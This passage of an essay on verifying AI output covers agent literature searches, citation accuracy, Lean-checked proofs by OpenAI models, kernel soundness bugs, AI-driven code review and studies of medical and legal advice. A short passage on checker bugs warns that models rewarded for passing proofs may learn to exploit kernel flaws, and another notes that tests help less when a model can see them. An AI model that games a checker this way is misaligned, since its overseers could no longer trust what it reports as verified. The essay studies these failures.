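Checking for omissions is sometimes quick. The answer to one of the questions is a list of every country with 1 to 2 million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunization rate of at least 85%, according to World Bank data for 2023. You can download and filter the data to find both missing and wrong countries, because the World Bank's table determines which countries belong on the list. Gupta and colleagues mention a typical real-world request that is harder to check, for every clinical trial of an mRNA vaccine that started in 2024.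 You can confirm each trial in an answer quickly, but you can't be sure that any one table has them all.

Research agents do worse at finding academic literature. *TaxoBench* (2026) compared the papers that agents found on a topic with those that experts had cited. The best of seven agents, based on o3, found 21% of the experts' papers. In a repeat of the test, none of three newer agents found more than about 25%. They improved mainly by listing more papers, so a smaller share of each list matched the experts'. Experts also leave out relevant papers, so not every mismatch is a mistake. But a student who treated an agent's list as complete would probably miss most of what a specialist would cite.

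You can roughly estimate how many papers are missing by comparing two lists. Suppose one search finds 20 relevant papers, a separate search finds 15, and 10 papers are on both lists. The second search found half of the papers on the first list, so if it found about half of all the relevant papers, there are about 30 in total. The two lists together contain 25, which leaves about five that neither search found. This is probably an underestimate, because both searches are likely to find the famous papers and miss the obscure ones.

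When the result is a report, its citations also need checking. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarizes two evaluations, each with 100 tasks. In the first, from 2025, the cited page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. The second, from 2026, used tasks from real use of Perplexity, and the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. The two evaluations graded different things, so the lower scores don't mean that citations got worse.

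In a report with 60 cited claims, 94% accuracy would leave about four unsupported claims, and 78% would leave about 13. Checking all 60 at a minute each would take an hour, which may be as long as the search the report replaced. If you check ten at random, you have a 92% chance of finding at least one unsupported claim in the less accurate report, but only a 46% chance in the more accurate one. You can therefore identify a careless report by checking a small sample, but you can't confirm that every claim is supported.

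Even perfect citations don't show that a report is complete. *DRBench Pro* (2026) treats support for the claims and missing information as separate questions. A report can also exaggerate what its sources found. *DeepFact* (2026) lists such errors, including turning limited findings into absolutes, claiming to be exhaustive without support, and citing studies with opposite trends as though they confirmed each other. Yu and colleagues add that agents may rely too heavily on the sources they find first and fill gaps in the evidence from memory. The Proto-Semitic reader similarly complained that Claude had presented two studies as a consensus. Both studies exist, so clicking the links wouldn't have been enough to reveal the problem.

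## Proofs and programs: hard questions with mechanical checks

Some questions are much harder than those a report covers, but a computer can check the whole answer. Mathematical proofs are the best example, and programs with good tests come close. With a report, clicking the links won't tell you whether the sources were weighed sensibly.

The case for using a language model is strongest when a question is hard but its answer can be checked mechanically. You probably couldn't answer such a question yourself in a reasonable time, so even a small chance of success is valuable, and wrong answers do little harm because the check rejects them.

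Asking a model may not be expensive. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August 2026, includes results such as new limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space. OpenAI says the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Attempts at other problems may have cost more, but a mathematician could easily spend years on one of the ten.

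In November, OpenAI proved that the number of steps needed to multiply two $n\times n$ matrices grows like $n^{9/4}$. Part of the proof rules out every faster method. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he had never expected ruling out faster methods to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science.

Relying on a model that usually fails makes sense only if the check almost never accepts a wrong answer, and mathematicians have such a check.

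### How a proof checker works

Lean is a proof checker, a program that tests every step of a formally written proof, such as a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even.

1. You write the statement in Lean's language, using a definition of "even" as twice some whole number.
2. You or a model write the proof. It calls the two numbers $2k$ and $2m$, and gives $k+m$ as the whole number whose double is their sum.
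3. Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, checks that each step follows from a definition, an axiom or an earlier result. Here it has to get from $2k+2m$ to $2(k+m)$, which the distributive law allows. If the proof gave $km$ instead of $k+m$, the kernel would reject it.
4. You ask Lean to list the axioms behind the proof, which are the assumptions it takes for granted. Three are standard. If someone has left a gap in the proof, it shows up as an extra axiom.

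A proof of a famous open problem may run to millions of lines, but the kernel checks it the same way as any other proof. The result doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof, or on how many attempts failed first.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends more precautions for proofs that might be malicious, including AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed. You write a "challenge" file containing only the statements you want proved. A program called comparator then builds the proof in isolation and checks that it proves exactly those statements, using only the axioms you allow. It can also check the proof with several independently written kernels.

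None of this can establish that the statement is the one you intended, so a person still has to read it.

### The Fourier transform

The Fourier transform turns $N$ samples of a signal, such as a sound, into $N$ numbers that describe how much of each frequency the signal contains. If the samples are $x_0,\dots,x_{N-1}$, the outputs are

$$X_k=\sum_{j=0}^{N-1}x_j\,e^{-2\pi i jk/N}.$$

Each output of the discrete Fourier transform is a weighted sum of all $N$ samples, so computing the outputs one at a time takes about $N^2$ operations. The fast Fourier transform (FFT), which Cooley and Tukey published in 1965, reuses intermediate sums and needs only about $N\log N$. For 1,024 samples, that is roughly 10,000 operations instead of a million. MRI scanners and mobile phones depend on the FFT. It was a long-standing open question whether the factor of $\log N$ was necessary.

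On November 24, 2026, OpenAI proved that it isn't. As Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains, the result is about linear circuits. Each gate in such a circuit takes two values that are already available and forms a weighted sum of them, and the cost is the number of gates. OpenAI proved that for every $\varepsilon>0$, with suitable constants $c$ and $C_\varepsilon$,

$$c\,N\sqrt{\log N}\;\le\;\text{fewest gates}\;\le\;C_\varepsilon\,N(\log N)^{1/2+\varepsilon}.$$

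In other words, the best possible circuit needs about $N\sqrt{\log N}$ gates.

Describing circuits this small is enough to prove the upper bound. The lower bound is a claim about every possible circuit, so trying out circuits could never confirm it. Earlier proofs of an $N\log N$ lower bound relied on restrictions, such as a 1973 proof's assumption that no weight in the circuit was larger than 1. OpenAI's proof shows that any small enough circuit would yield a matrix of a certain simple form, and that the Fourier transform rules out such a matrix. This reduces a claim about infinitely many circuits to a finite argument that a computer can check.

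OpenAI wrote both bounds in Lean, along with a challenge file. Maier describes the file as short and readable, and finds that its statements match the paper. The file defines a gate, the cost of a circuit and the Fourier transform, so a reader can compare these definitions with the paper without following the 41 pages of mathematics. OpenAI didn't formalize one consequence about multiplying polynomials.

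Within a day, a blogger called Ikesan had rebuilt the formal proof on an Apple M1 Max, which took about four hours. Ikesan found no gaps and no axioms beyond the standard three, and all 241 relevant definitions and other constants matched the challenge. To test the comparison itself, Ikesan changed the power of $\log N$ in the statement to 1/3, and the altered version failed, as it should. Ikesan used only Lean's standard kernel, outside the official isolated environment, and had to patch four compatibility problems by hand.

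So one person with one computer could check in an afternoon the answer to a question that had been open for decades, which means premise 4 is clearly wrong in this case.

The result won't make phones faster. Maier estimates it could speed up the transform of a million samples at most four- or fivefold, since $\sqrt{\log N}$ is only about 4.5 at that size. The circuit model also leaves out the time a real computer spends moving data, and the circuit's weights may be huge or numerically delicate.

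### Proving the right statement

The human part of the check isn't always this easy. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The statement is that $a^n+b^n\ne c^n$ for all natural numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ and every $n\ge 3$. But 0 is a natural number in Lean, and $0^3+0^3=0^3$, so the statement is false.

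Someone would notice that mistake quickly, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. The twin prime conjecture, for example, is that for every $n$ there is a prime $p$ greater than $n$ for which $p+2$ is also prime. Suppose someone wrote instead that for every $n$ there is a prime $p$ such that, *if* $p$ is greater than $n$, then $p+2$ is prime. You can prove this version by choosing $p=3$ every time, since 5 is prime. Lean would accept the proof, although it would not help prove the conjecture.

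Sometimes the formal statement is correct but covers less than the paper does. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Xena counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code. In about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4, and OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) notes that Lean accepted a single counterexample to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which is enough to disprove it, while the accompanying papers cover infinitely many.

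A statement can also be too long to read comfortably. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Axiom, an AI company, has a formal proof of the classification, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. These include the definitions of the "sporadic" groups, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all.

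A formal proof doesn't guarantee that the written proof beside it is correct. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, doesn't correspond to its written proof. They also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem. So no method works for every text, but an expert may still translate a particular one without trouble. To know whether a theorem is true, you need only the formal proof and a correct statement of the theorem, but if you want to learn from the written argument, somebody has to check that too.

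### Proofs that people have to read

Checking a proof by reading it can take years. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no packing of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges. The proof was about 300 pages long and relied on extensive computer calculations. A panel of 12 referees at the *Annals of Mathematics* worked on it for about four years and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but couldn't certify all the calculations. Hales then led a team that completed a formal proof in 2014, more than a decade after starting.

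Formal proofs used to be a poor way to save effort because, although the computer did the checking, somebody had to write the proof in a form it could check. Cook (2026) writes in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that this work was "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently. Now a model can do it. For the ten results in August, the model that found the solutions also translated them into Lean.

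Without that translation, experts still have to read the proof. In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presented a model's attempts at ten research problems and acknowledged that the attempts were hard to verify without expert review. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes a similar warning about October's papers, that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Three papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error.

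Even an expert may feel less obliged to read a proof if it has a Lean version. One of August's ten results concerned games between players who share quantum particles. A researcher who had proved a weaker version of the result in 2016 presumed in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the new proof was correct, because there was supposedly a Lean version.

### Mistakes in the checker

A proof checker is itself a program and can have bugs. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a formal "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you keep halving even numbers and replacing odd ones with three times the number plus one, you always reach 1. The disproof was invalid, but the proof checker Lean accepted it because it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. According to the developers' account, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel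 soundness bug #14576*, someone traced the problem three days later, and the developers released a fix within an hour of the report.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains that the bug could have made comparator accept a false proof too. Nanoda, a separately written kernel, didn't have this bug, but it had recently had a different one, and Kumar demonstrated that one proof could exploit both. Using several kernels makes a false result less likely but doesn't rule it out.

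*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, gives another false proof. It uses a mismatch between the mathematical definition and the compiled code of a Lean function that extracts part of a text. For one byte at an astronomically large position, the definition returned nothing, while the compiled code returned the whole text. The firm could therefore prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and a contradiction lets you prove anything. The kernel wasn't at fault. The proof relied on an extra axiom that trusts compiled code, and this axiom appeared in the proof's list of axioms.

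These bugs matter more for AI-written proofs than for human ones. A mathematician is unlikely to stumble on a flaw in the kernel, but a model trained with a reward for every proof that passes may learn to look for one. In slides by de Moura, who created Lean, the mathematician Terence Tao warns that this kind of training is very good at finding such backdoors.

### Programs that pass their tests

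The text-extraction fault also illustrates why programs are harder to check than proofs. You can test a program in seconds, but the test covers only the inputs you try, and few people would think to ask for a byte at an astronomically large position.

An ordinary program can fail in the same way. Suppose a model writes a function that treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year. It gives the right answer for every year from 1901 to 2099, so it would pass any test that used only those years. It would be wrong about 2100, which isn't a leap year. You could find this mistake by reading the function, which is one line long, but finding a similar mistake in a large program could take as long as writing the program yourself.

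Tests are also less useful when the model can see them, as William Bowman found with the grammar program.

Programmers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program is correct. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026) describes how a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, from C into Lean. The new version passed the library's tests, and the AI then proved that if you compress any data smaller than a gigabyte, at any compression level, and decompress the result, you get the original data back. De Moura gives the full theorem in another set of slides.

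That rules out a very serious kind of fault, but not others. A program that "compresses" a file by leaving it unchanged would satisfy the same theorem. So would one that took a week, or one whose files no other program could open. You'd need further theorems or tests for size, speed and compatibility, and someone would have to think of them.

### When a company writes twice as much code

Most companies check new code by having people read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how this process changed at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. Output was measured by the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues usually review before merging them into the program. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

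The company reached its goal. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. To estimate how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, relative to developers whose use hadn't changed. Their main estimate is a factor of about 1.5. The rest of the increase happened among all developers at the same time, so it may or may not have come from AI.

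More people were also writing code, so the total number of pull requests rose by a factor of 3.1, while the number of reviewers rose by a factor of only 1.5. The company dealt with this mainly by automating reviews:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| With an AI review | 19% | 84% |

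Since there were about three times as many pull requests, these shares imply that the number with no human review rose roughly ninefold.

The company got around the limit of human review by having people read a smaller share of the code, and its output doubled. This doesn't seem to have caused an immediate disaster. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

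But developers only revert a change when they notice something wrong with it, and a security hole may go unnoticed for years. He and his colleagues acknowledge that their measures would miss many defects and maintenance problems. The company also gave its developers unlimited use of AI tools and had many new projects, where the gains were larger, so its results are probably better than average.

### More code, but few more releases

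Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed code further, up to its release. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, and compared what the two did next. For developers who used all three kinds of tool (autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone), they estimate these increases:

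| Output | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

They explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, and neither is a good substitute for the other. Their estimates fit an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25, where 0 would mean that extra code is useless without extra human effort. If the earlier stage produced unlimited output and human effort stayed the same, the next stage would grow by a factor of only

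$$(1-\theta)^{-1/3},$$

where $\theta$ is the percentage by which its output first rises when the earlier stage produces 1% more. If $\theta$ is 0.5, this factor is 1.26, so unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by just 26%.

The human effort in the model includes design and coordination as well as checking, so checking may not be the only thing holding releases back. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* quotes the researchers as saying that developers must still "test, polish, and iterate toward market fit", and only testing is clearly checking. Release counts can also mislead, because a team that releases a new version every month will have the same number of releases even if each contains twice as many improvements.

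Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. New apps became more common in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any. Better checking might help if the extra apps were full of faults, but not if nobody wanted them. Their data can't separate poor quality from the difficulty of finding users.

### Will checking stay expensive?

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that checking will become the main limit on what AI can contribute. It assumes that automating a task keeps getting cheaper as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, while the cost of checking the result depends on human time and experience, which can't grow nearly as fast. A growing share of work would then be cheap to produce but too expensive to check. The number of people who can check it might even shrink, because experts learn by doing the routine work that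 AI takes over.

When a proof is written in Lean, a computer does most of the checking that used to take specialists' time. People still have to read the statement of the theorem, which takes no longer if the proof is a thousand times longer. Once mathematicians have checked a definition and added it to Lean's standard library, others can reuse it without checking it again.

But OpenAI's October release gives the prediction some support. More than a month later, nobody had systematically run the basic tests on many of the papers, although Xena saw no reason to expect any to fail. When hundreds of results arrive at once, even a little human work on each can take a long time.

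The software company fits the prediction in one respect, because careful human review didn't speed up. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the increase. AI review spread very quickly, though, and it's unclear whether it's good enough to replace human review.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* warns that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because the checker may share the model's blind spots and miss its errors.

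In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. Of the points that only AI reviewers raised, 81.8% were correct. But two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two humans and 5.1% for a human and an AI. Some of that overlap may come from both AI reviewers noticing the same real problem, but a second AI reviewer probably still adds less than a person would.

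A proof checker's kernel applies fixed rules, so it can't accept a proof with a gap just because the argument sounds plausible. But it needs an exact statement of what counts as a right answer, and nobody writes one for most changes to a company's software. So a reviewer, human or AI, has to judge whether the change does what the team wanted.

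## Answers the asker cannot check

People had to act on advice they couldn't check long before chatbots. In 1973 the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni described services whose quality the buyer can't judge even after using them, which economists now call credence goods. One of their examples was the removal of an appendix, which is the right choice only if the appendix is diseased. The patient can't tell afterwards whether it was.

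Many of a chatbot's answers are credence goods, meaning that you can't judge their quality even after using them. If you ask how to put up a shelf, you'll soon find out whether the answer was any good, but if you ask whether you can deduct an expense from your taxes and nobody ever audits you, you won't find out whether the answer was right.

Patients pay surgeons a great deal for judgments they can't check, and most of them are right to, because they assess the surgeon instead. This counts against premise 3, that an unchecked answer is worth little.

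### How a novice chooses between experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman examined how people do this in "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001). Goldman imagines a novice who has to decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe, and considers five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments the experts give, and how well each answers the other
- whether other experts agree
- what people qualified to judge the experts think of them, including degrees and licenses
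- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

Goldman doesn't expect the novice to follow technical arguments. The novice might still notice that only one expert answers every objection, but Goldman warns that a well-coached witness can seem better informed just by speaking smoothly.

A model has that polish on almost every subject. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to the sort of questions patients ask. The physicians saw clear differences between the three and rated ChatGPT's answers the most accurate and complete. The laypeople liked all three and hardly distinguished between them. The ChatGPT answers that physicians rated more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand, so a patient who preferred the clearest answer might have picked a worse one. The group of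 raters was very small, but the results fit Goldman's warning.

Credentials are also a weaker guide to a model than to a person. A lawyer's license shows that somebody has examined the lawyer, and a client can claim damages for negligent advice. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) examines 153 Reddit accounts of people using AI for legal problems to find what takes the place of a license. A minority compared several models or asked other Reddit users to criticize the advice. Most accounts mentioned no check, and Owens and colleagues conclude that the advice was persuasive because it read like a lawyer's and was reassuring.

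An institution's approval of an AI tool may also mean less than it seems to. When New York's court system approves a tool for its staff, it confirms that the technology is safe to use, not that the tool suits any particular task (Williams, 2026, *From Process to Evidence*).

Language models have less of a conflict of interest than a surgeon or a mechanic, who often sells the remedy along with the diagnosis. That conflict is why credence goods, whose quality the buyer can't judge, are prone to fraud. A chatbot isn't paid for the operation it recommends, so it can be a useful second opinion even if it's less accurate than the surgeon. It has its own biases, though, because the people who rated its answers during training may have preferred what they wanted to hear.

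Agreement and track records are the most promising of Goldman's five sources of evidence for judging a model, but people who use models every day disagree about how much a good track record should reassure them.

### A slightly less reliable colleague

In an online exchange after the release of GPT-5, one heavy user described treating a model like a somewhat less trustworthy colleague. People don't double-check everything a colleague tells them. It's usually enough to remember that what they said is probably true but might not be.

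The user also argued that models are most reliable about the things a newcomer most needs. A model may get details wrong, but it describes a subject in the terms and structure that experts use, and it won't invent a whole account of how bankruptcy law works. After asking a model about data center security, the user didn't trust every detail but was fairly sure they understood the general outline of the subject much better.

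The reply was that if you ask a colleague about crop rotation or Spain in the 17th century, they will usually admit that they don't know, unless they're trying to impress you. A model is much more likely to give you a plausible answer. The critic, who had tested models on reproductive biology, didn't think you could avoid this by staying away from risky subjects. In every subject, models start to make things up not far beyond the standard questions. The boundary is irregular, and a non-expert usually can't tell when they have crossed it.

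Some made-up numbers show how much an "I don't know" is worth. Suppose that out of 100 questions, a colleague gets 70 right and 5 wrong, and declines to answer 25. A model answers all 100 and gets 85 right and 15 wrong. If each right answer gains you $B$ and each wrong one loses you $L$, the colleague is worth $70B-5L$ and the model $85B-15L$. The model is better when

$$L<1.5B.$$

So the model is the better source for background reading, where a false belief does about as much harm as a true one does good, but the colleague is better for a decision in which a mistake would do ten times as much harm as a right answer would do good. Training models to state their uncertainty would narrow the difference between them.

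The claim that models get the general picture right is harder to defend. Another participant relied heavily on models for a research project in February 2025, then read more without them and concluded that the models had given a very misleading big picture. Claude's answer about the Proto-Semitic homeland had a similar fault, because it used real studies but reported a consensus that didn't exist.

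Some of the evidence on the other side concerns answers the asker can check. One person setting up a recording studio estimated that models made things up about half the time, including camera menus, but still found them more useful than Google. You discover that a menu doesn't exist as soon as you look for it on the camera, but you have no similar way to notice that a summary of bankruptcy law has left out an exception.

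### Experts who disagree about the answer

In April 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen argued for bringing hard questions to models in *A note on o3 and AGI*, a post on the blog Marginal Revolution. He suggested asking OpenAI's o3 why Roberto Bolaño's prose is so electrifying, why the artist David Burliuk's early works cost more than his late ones, and how Trump's trade policy would affect Knoxville, Tennessee. He admitted that o3 made mistakes and that simple questions could trick it, but thought it easily beat people on a wide range of topics.

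None of these questions has an answer key, so the case depends on Cowen's ability to judge the answers. He had even talked to the person at the center of the Burliuk market. Someone who had never heard of Burliuk would have nothing to compare the answer with.

Being unable to check an answer doesn't make it less likely to be right. If o3 explains Burliuk's prices correctly, the explanation is as true for a beginner as for a collector. But a beginner can't pick out the bad explanations as a collector can, so a beginner who follows Cowen's advice is relying on Cowen's opinion of how good the answers are on average.

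In December 2024 Cowen called an earlier model, OpenAI's o1, "a very good economist" and challenged readers to stump it. Scott Sumner, a monetary economist, disagreed. On Econlib he went through an essay that o1 had written for Cowen about why inflation is hard to predict, and called it "mostly a mix of empty clichés and irrelevant comments".

Sumner said the essay was wrong to claim that measures of the money supply had once been dependable guides to future inflation, although many textbooks suggest this. He also objected that the essay didn't mention that central banks now pay interest on reserves, which he considered a key reason why those measures track the money that central banks create less closely than they used to.

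One commenter partly blamed the question, which required o1 to argue for a conclusion Cowen had chosen. The commenter then asked for arguments on both sides, and Sumner thought the result was better than many economics students would manage.

A reader who knows neither economist's field faces Goldman's problem again, with two experts disagreeing about a model instead of about inflation. The model is from 2024, and current ones may well satisfy Sumner, but the reader would still need someone like Sumner to find that out.

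Sumner was already highly impressed by AI outside monetary economics. He noticed that this resembled "Gell-Mann amnesia", Michael Crichton's name for finding a newspaper full of errors on a subject you know and then trusting it on the next page. If a model disappoints you on your own subject, that is some evidence that its answers on other subjects are flawed too. The evidence is weaker if your subject is unusually obscure, since models do better on topics that many people have written about.

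### A track record on questions that defeat search

Goldman thought an expert's track record might be a novice's best evidence of whether to trust them. You may not understand how an astronomer predicts an eclipse, but you can see whether it happens on the predicted day. With a credence good, you can't check the result yourself even afterwards, so someone else has to test the adviser on questions with known answers.

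*GPQA* (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023) is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, designed to be "Google-proof". It was meant to help researchers study how people might supervise AI systems that can answer questions their supervisors cannot. Experts who had a PhD in the subject, or were working towards one, got 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, even though they could use the whole web and spent more than half an hour on each question. Random guessing would have scored 25%.

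GPT-4 scored 39% at the time. Two years later, in November 2025, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.9% on the benchmark's "Diamond" subset, 198 questions that experts agreed on and most non-experts got wrong.

On questions like these, a non-expert who searches the web is wrong about two-thirds of the time, while a model is wrong about one time in twelve. The model's answer is therefore the safer choice, however much harm a mistake would do. Premise 3 is clearly wrong here, because the model's unchecked answer is more useful than what most askers could work out with a search engine.

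Asking an expert in the subject might be better still, or doing nothing until one is available. But the main limit on this result is that each GPQA question contains all the necessary information and lists four possible answers, exactly one of which is right. A person with a real problem has to decide which facts to mention, and a model's record on complete questions may not predict how well it does on incomplete ones.

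### Medical advice for the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how much the person asking benefits from a model's accuracy. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday medical problems, such as a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the best response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions to consider in each scenario.

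Bean and colleagues randomly assigned each of 1,298 adults in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went directly to a trusted website, most often the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
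|---|---|---|
| Models given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using those models | below 34.5% | below 44.2% |

The people who used a model were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the model users named one, about 47% of the control group would have.

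The models lost accuracy in two stages. First, people often left out necessary information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of it, and in 9 of those the person never gave the rest. As a result, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with 91% to 99% when given the whole scenario.

The second loss matters most for premise 3. Even when a model had mentioned a relevant condition, people often left it out of their answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant. Choosing at random from the models' suggestions would have given about 34%, so people could barely tell good suggestions from bad ones.

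One participant explained a choice by saying that the AI had "seemed pretty confident", which was no help in judging the answer. Another used a better method, holding back a symptom and later using it to test the model's suggestions, which works without medical training.

The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a type of bleeding around the brain. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

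Bean and colleagues found that tests without human participants would not have revealed the problem. A model's scores on medical exam questions hardly predicted how well people did when using it. When another model played the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did.

The trial ran from August to October 2024, so its models are now old. Newer ones may ask better questions, which would help with the first loss. They could also reduce the second by suggesting fewer wrong conditions, but the trial can't show whether they do. The participants were reading about somebody else's symptoms, and a person in pain might describe their own more fully or more chaotically.

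Another experiment compared a language model with a symptom checker, a program that takes users through a series of questions. Laypeople's decisions about where to seek care were right 54.8% of the time before they used the language model and 54.2% afterwards. The symptom checker raised accuracy from 53.2% to 64.5%. That suggests people can benefit from medical advice they can't check if the program collects the relevant facts from them and gives a clear recommendation.

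More recent research has involved doctors who can judge the chatbot's answers. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* describes a study in *The Lancet* of 98 patients in Boston, who talked to a chatbot up to five days before seeing a doctor. In more than half of cases, the chatbot's suggestions included the diagnosis that was eventually confirmed. Doctors watched the conversations as they happened and received the transcripts before the appointment, so the patients didn't have to decide which suggestion to believe.

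Wrong answers can mislead doctors too. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) gave 46 doctors a model's answers to 16 questions each, without telling them that some of the answers and citations were wrong. The doctors became more accurate overall, but they also relied on answers they should have rejected.

### Asking a second model

If you can't judge an answer, you could ask another model and see whether it agrees. On Goldman's account, how much evidence that agreement adds depends on how independent the two models are. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru says, a thousand of them provide no more evidence than the guru alone.

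Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, and they make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

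Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time. If they made their mistakes on unrelated questions, they would both be wrong only 1% of the time, and with 60% of those errors matching, an answer they agreed on would be wrong about 0.7% of the time. But hard questions tend to be hard for both. If they're both wrong 6% of the time, an answer they agree on is wrong about

$$\frac{0.6\times 6}{86+0.6\times 6}\approx 4\%$$

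of the time. Agreement has still removed more than half the risk, for perhaps a minute's work. Disagreement is useful in a different way, because it shows that at least one model is wrong, and you can then save an expert's time for those questions.

You can also ask a second model to check the first one's answer instead of producing its own. Yang objects that this is circular. If checking an answer is almost as hard as finding it, a model that can't be trusted to find the answer can't be trusted to check it either.

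Yang is right that the second model can't certify the first, but "circular" is a little too strong. A checker that is no better than the solver still adds information if it makes different mistakes, so the value of a second model depends mainly on how correlated the two models' errors are. The objection is most serious when both models come from the same company and see the same text, and weaker when the checker can use something the solver didn't, such as a database.

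Legal citations show both the value and the limits of such a checker. As Williams reports, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson planted errors in legal briefs and asked AI systems to find them. The most thorough system found 83% of the errors, but more than half of the citations it flagged were correct. If a brief had 100 citations, 12 of them wrong, that system would catch about 10 and might also flag 15 good ones. A lawyer would then look up 25 citations instead of 100 and miss about two errors. This could save a lot of time on an internal memo, but it isn't good enough for a brief if a judge might fine the lawyer for one invented case.

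The systems reliably detected cases that didn't exist and names that didn't match. They often missed wrong page references and real cases that the brief misdescribed, which are the errors that take a person longest to find.

### The verification-value paradox

Lawyers can't safely skip checking a model's output, because they are accountable to a court for every statement they file. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that as AI makes legal work more efficient, lawyers have a correspondingly greater duty to verify its output by hand, so its net value to them is often negligible. The Lawyer Mag's *Lawyers should weigh possible reputational cost of AI use* quotes the reasoning that the more we trust AI, the more its mistakes harm clients. A database of court cases involving invented citations and similar errors now has more than 2,000 entries.

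This is a version of premise 4 for a profession where $L$ is large. In Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a practitioner replied that verification isn't a new burden, because lawyers already check junior colleagues' memos and expert reports. The practitioner also pointed out that Yuvaraj had no data showing that cases found by AI take longer to verify than cases found in other ways.

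A British lawyer with more than thirty years' experience replied in the comments that no data was needed. A case cited in a legal textbook exists, but if a model has invented one, you could spend a long time looking for it before you were sure it didn't exist.

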